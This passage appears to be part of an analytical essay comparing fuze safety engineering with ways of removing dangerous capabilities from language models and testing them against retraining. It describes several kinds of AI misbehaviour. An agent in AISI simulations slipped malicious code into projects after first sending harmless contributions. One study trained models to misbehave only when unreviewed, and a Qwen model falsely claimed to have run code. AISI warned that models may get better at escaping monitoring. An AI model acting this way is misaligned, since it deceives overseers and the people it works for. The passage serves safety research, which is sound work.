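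Conditions as good as those of a launch are hard to find for a model. Fowler advised fuze designers to choose stimuli unique to launch and to accept them only within a short period and in a set order. Launch acceleration comes close to this ideal for many missiles. Nothing in the text of a request comes close, because a security engineer testing a company's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same words and supply the same code.

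Developers therefore look for evidence outside the conversation, such as the customer's identity and the terms of a contract. This is sensible, but this evidence usually all reaches the model through one account. If a criminal takes over the account, every condition appears to be met at once. In Fowler's terms, this is a common mode failure, and more checks at registration would not prevent it.

### Separate parts and shared skills

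In Fowler's simplest drawing of a safety and arming device, the detonator, the barrier and the explosives beyond it are separate components, so an engineer can replace the barrier without altering the charge. Fowler also wanted the whole device to remain separate from the rest of the weapon. Each extra function constrains the design, and he thought the ability to find satisfactory solutions then falls almost exponentially. Extra functions could also draw attention away from safety.

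In an ordinary language model, neither the capability nor the safeguard is a distinct object like the charge and barrier in a fuze. The same weights translate letters, write programs and explain chemistry, and refusal training adjusts those same weights.

AISI's simulations show how much a dangerous ability can overlap with useful ones. To carry out its attacks, Astra had to understand a software project, write code for it, submit the code for review and reply to reviewers. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first. Programmers pay for models that can do these things. Writing the malicious part may take some specialised knowledge, which the model's developer could try to remove, but much of the attack relied on ordinary skills, and a model stripped of all of them could not work as a programming assistant.

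Separation is incomplete in fuzes as well. Fowler conceded that total independence between safety features is impossible. His definition of a lock that responds to acceleration includes the portions of the housing and of the moving part that help prevent arming. Engineers need enough separation for the purpose, and they have to show that they have it. The experiments with gradient routing suggest that training can provide some separation in a network too, at least in small models. Separation will probably be more complete for a narrow body of facts, such as the properties of particular viruses, than for a general skill such as finding mistakes in code. The comparison with a removable charge therefore fits some parts of biology better than it fits hacking.

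A barrier can be separate from the model even where the skill cannot. An agent with no route to the internet cannot submit code to a stranger's project, however good it is at programming. After the July incident, AISI decided that internet access should be justified each time, and began building finer network controls into its cyber exercises. Such controls resemble the barrier in a fuze more closely than refusal training does, because they are outside the model and can stop an attempt that has already begun.

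However, they suit a laboratory better than a product, because many customers want an agent that can work on connected systems. They may also weaken with time. Help Net Security reports that AISI warned isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A fuze designer, by contrast, knows which detonator the barrier has to stop, and that detonator does not become more powerful.

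## How could capability removal be tested to a fuze-like standard?

Fuze engineers test a barrier by firing the detonator and measuring what gets past. The equivalent test for a language model is to retrain it and measure how much retraining it takes to restore the removed ability. Researchers have run many such tests, but each team chose its own amount of data and definition of success, so the tests do not yet amount to a standard.

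### The cost of recovery as a threshold

The fuze standard defines "armed" by a measured threshold. A model could have one too, namely the smallest amount of retraining that restores a stated share of the removed ability. Evaluators can measure this amount in training data, computation or trainable parameters, which are the weights that retraining is allowed to change. The share restored is

(score after retraining − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal).

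For example, Ataee and Triantafillou retrained an RMU model on 50 documents and restored about 99% of the dangerous biology ability it had lost, or (69.4 − 32.9) ÷ (69.8 − 32.9). Restoring 90% therefore took at most 50 documents. The number of tokens Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology fully is the same kind of threshold.

Choosing the share is a safety judgement. An attacker who lacks one step of a procedure may need only a small part of the ability, and that part could return with much less retraining than the full ability. Evaluators can detect this by trying increasing amounts of retraining and reporting how much of the ability returns at each amount, much as the progressive arming test measures a barrier at each position.

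The minimum effort needed to recover a removed capability is that of the easiest attack anyone could devise. Experiments can only put an upper bound on it, because a successful attack shows that recovery takes no more effort than that attack did, and a failed one shows only that one method did not work at one level of effort.

### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues measured recovery by the number of weights trained. They fine-tuned only a small number of randomly chosen weights and compared the improvement with that from full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. In a model with a billion weights, 10,000 is 0.001% of the total.

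The relationship followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve and held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models. The figures are upper bounds, so fewer weights might be enough if they were chosen better.

A hundred numbers can hardly contain a new skill, so such a quick recovery suggests that the skill was already there. But the count alone can't show whether an ability was uncovered or taught. Like the speed of relearning, it must be compared with a baseline from a model without the ability. The 2025 paper claims only "a potential route" to making the distinction.

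A follow-up measures information instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same test score and both improve with training. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), for i = 1 to n,

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the *i*-th correct answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. L is the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on new questions. A model that already expects the right answer needs few bits, and a surprised one needs many.

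Suppose two models each train on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.3 bits. The first drops to 0.3 bits after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its EDL is about 850 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed about a hundred times as much information.

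Experiments have found differences of about this size. *Bits That Count* reports that uncovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion weights on arithmetic and reasoning. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the information it needed for a related task fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

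This separates the two cases better than a score does, but EDL depends on the training method, so a defence that slows fine-tuning could raise EDL while leaving all the knowledge in place. The multiplication result also suggests that the boundary is gradual, since related knowledge makes a missing ability easier to teach.

A control model helps with both problems. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer, and five controls that never did so. Ten kinds of prompt attack did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on open examples of the misbehaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters, and the models with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than the controls.

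The fraction of parameters trained has to be large enough for one group to learn the behaviour but small enough that the other does not. One open-weight Qwen model had a known hidden behaviour of falsely claiming to have run code. Training 5% of a set of parameters added to the model produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. Training the same 5% produced neither of two other behaviours that the model was not known to have.

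Kane and colleagues tested models' tendencies rather than their capabilities, and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Their design would still suit tests of capability removal. The control would be a model that had never seen the material, as in Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment. If the treated model learned faster than the control, the removal was probably incomplete.

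### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss before release was a worst-case test of this kind. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers retrained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They compared this version, and others trained further in biology and cybersecurity, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, which the company had judged below its "High" level of risk.

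| Subject | Result for retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point above o3 on tacit knowledge, below it on the rest; still worse than human experts at debugging protocols |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average; about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Never better than o3; little gain from retraining; no success in simulated networks without hints |

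Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity the original model had not refused the tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical on an attacker's own computer but would probably attract attention on someone else's network.

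The test also produced some evidence that only partly filtering a subject out of the training data does not remove the capability. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss against a powerful attacker but did not establish how much retraining would make it dangerous. They acknowledged that their training data was limited and that restoring the documents OpenAI's filter had removed might have improved the model further. They did not retrain the rival open models, so their comparison erred on the side of caution by overstating gpt-oss's relative capability.

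Comparing new models with existing ones can also let standards slip. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one added much risk. A fuze has to meet a fixed limit, regardless of how safe the fuzes already in service are.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release, and that current ready-made safeguards typically fail when people modify the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends checking how a model performs after such fine-tuning.

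Other assessments use less demanding tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model's biology skills with those of 12 other open models. The models answer each knowledge question in a single turn, without tools. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies on tests of scientific knowledge, experimental design and risky workflows to conclude that releasing its model is unlikely to add catastrophic chemical or biological risk. Scores like these help compare models but do not show what a retrained copy could do.

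### Arguments from inability and from safeguards

A test result supports a release only as part of an argument that the system's risk is acceptable. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, is called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. An inability argument is that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that it could not do so given measures such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even though it could.

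An inability argument is the natural choice for published weights because, unlike control and trustworthiness arguments, it does not depend on the developer keeping the weights secure.

To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators list the ways someone could use the model to cause harm and choose safe proxy tasks that a model used in those ways would have to be able to do. They then show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning. They also have to show that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it, that later changes will not add it, and that the evaluators are about as resourceful as real attackers.

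Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could be strong if the model had a wide margin of safety, for example by failing even much easier versions of the tasks. But they expected such arguments to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

OpenAI made what amounts to an inability argument for gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity even after robust fine-tuning.

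One step of the argument is open to question because Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, only briefly and only in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues had considered supervised fine-tuning the better way to show inability, because reinforcement learning can miss an ability if the model never tries the right approach. But their advice dates from early 2024, and developers have since used reinforcement learning much more to improve their models.

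*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability, meaning that the model can't cause the harm in question, and that later ones would need another basis. This has already happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra rules out an inability argument, so the company has to rely on safeguards. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for novel weapons amounts to an inability argument, though the company still put classifiers on the public version.

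Removing a capability is meant to make an inability argument possible again, but Clymer and colleagues classed unlearning as a control measure, which needs secure weights and continued checks that the knowledge has not returned. The relearning experiments support that classification, because a method that 50 documents can reverse does not make a published model incapable.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed inability argument for cybersecurity. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims that evaluators can test, such as the claim that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

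The template also lists ways the argument could fail, such as a state fine-tuning the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators do not have. Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit on overall risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

### Why one in a million is out of reach

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a developer would need to run about three million independent attacks without a success, by the rule of three. The cheapest full recovery of a large protein model by Maiwald and colleagues cost $47, and at that price three million attempts would cost $141 million. At $1 million each, the low end of the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed, they would cost $3 trillion.

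Even unlimited money would not make the attempts independent. They would all be directed at the same weights, so whatever defeated one attack would probably defeat similar ones. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts reveal roughly as much about the average success rate as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For three million attempts and a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about 100. A clean record in 100 independent attempts would rule out only success rates above about 3%.

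The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but people invent new methods. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes uncovered hidden capabilities long after a model's release. A new technique can raise the attack success rate for every copy in circulation.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* limits its argument to "stationary deployments", roughly those that do not change after testing. For human attackers, it requires evaluators to compare their own labour and skills with the attackers'. A developer can make that comparison for current attackers, but published weights will still be available in ten years to people with better tools.

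Fuze engineers avoid running three million trials by testing independent safety features separately. This works for published weights only if the developer can show that no single event defeats all the safety features. Retraining on dangerous papers is an obvious candidate for such an event, because a single run can remove refusals, reverse unlearning and teach a filtered model the material left out of its training data.

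Developers could still make a narrower, well-supported claim that a named team, with a given budget and set of methods, restored no more than a given share of the ability. This claim would not give the probability of a catastrophe, but other evaluators could repeat the test, and the claim would be out of date once someone found a cheaper attack.

### How the five methods compare

The table compares five methods on criteria adapted from fuze engineering. The omitted safeguards in the third column are the refusals, classifiers and access rules around a model. The measured thresholds come from different models and tests, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

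| Method | Path absent | Safe if a safeguard is omitted | Independent features | Measured threshold | Reversible for authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and classifiers | No: the weights keep the ability | No: nothing else holds it back | Partly: a classifier can be a separate model, but one prompt may defeat both | Very low: ten examples undid many refusals | Yes: the developer changes an account's access |
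| Unlearning | Rarely: most methods hide facts | Only against people who cannot retrain the model | No: one retraining run can undo it and the refusals | Low: 50 documents reversed five methods | Sometimes: if the developer keeps the original or can switch off the added weights |
| Data filtering | Largely: for facts the filter caught | Largely: until someone supplies the facts | Partly: another method resists supplied facts, but a combined attack beat both | Uncertain: from 100,000 to over 300 million tokens | Not directly: users need another model or an added adapter |
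| Masked module | No: the file still contains it | Only on a secure server: prompts cannot turn it on | Partly: the switch is separate from refusals, but a thief can change it | None: one setting restores the ability | Yes: the developer turns it on |
| Excised module | Partly: some knowledge stays in shared weights | Partly: that remaining knowledge is unprotected | Not shown: retraining may defeat it and the refusals | High in one small model: 92 million tokens | Yes: if the developer keeps the module |

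How much each column matters depends on who holds the weights. A masked module suits a hosted model, but data filtering or excision is better for published weights. The evidence for filtering is stronger because researchers have tested it on larger models against deliberate attempts to teach them the missing material.

The last column matters only if someone has a legitimate use for the ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, suggests deciding this separately for each ability. It recommends restricting help with evading DNA order screening for everyone, while offering help with designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots at different levels of access. A developer following this advice could filter out material on evading screening and put the other two abilities in removable modules, if training can separate them from the rest of biology.
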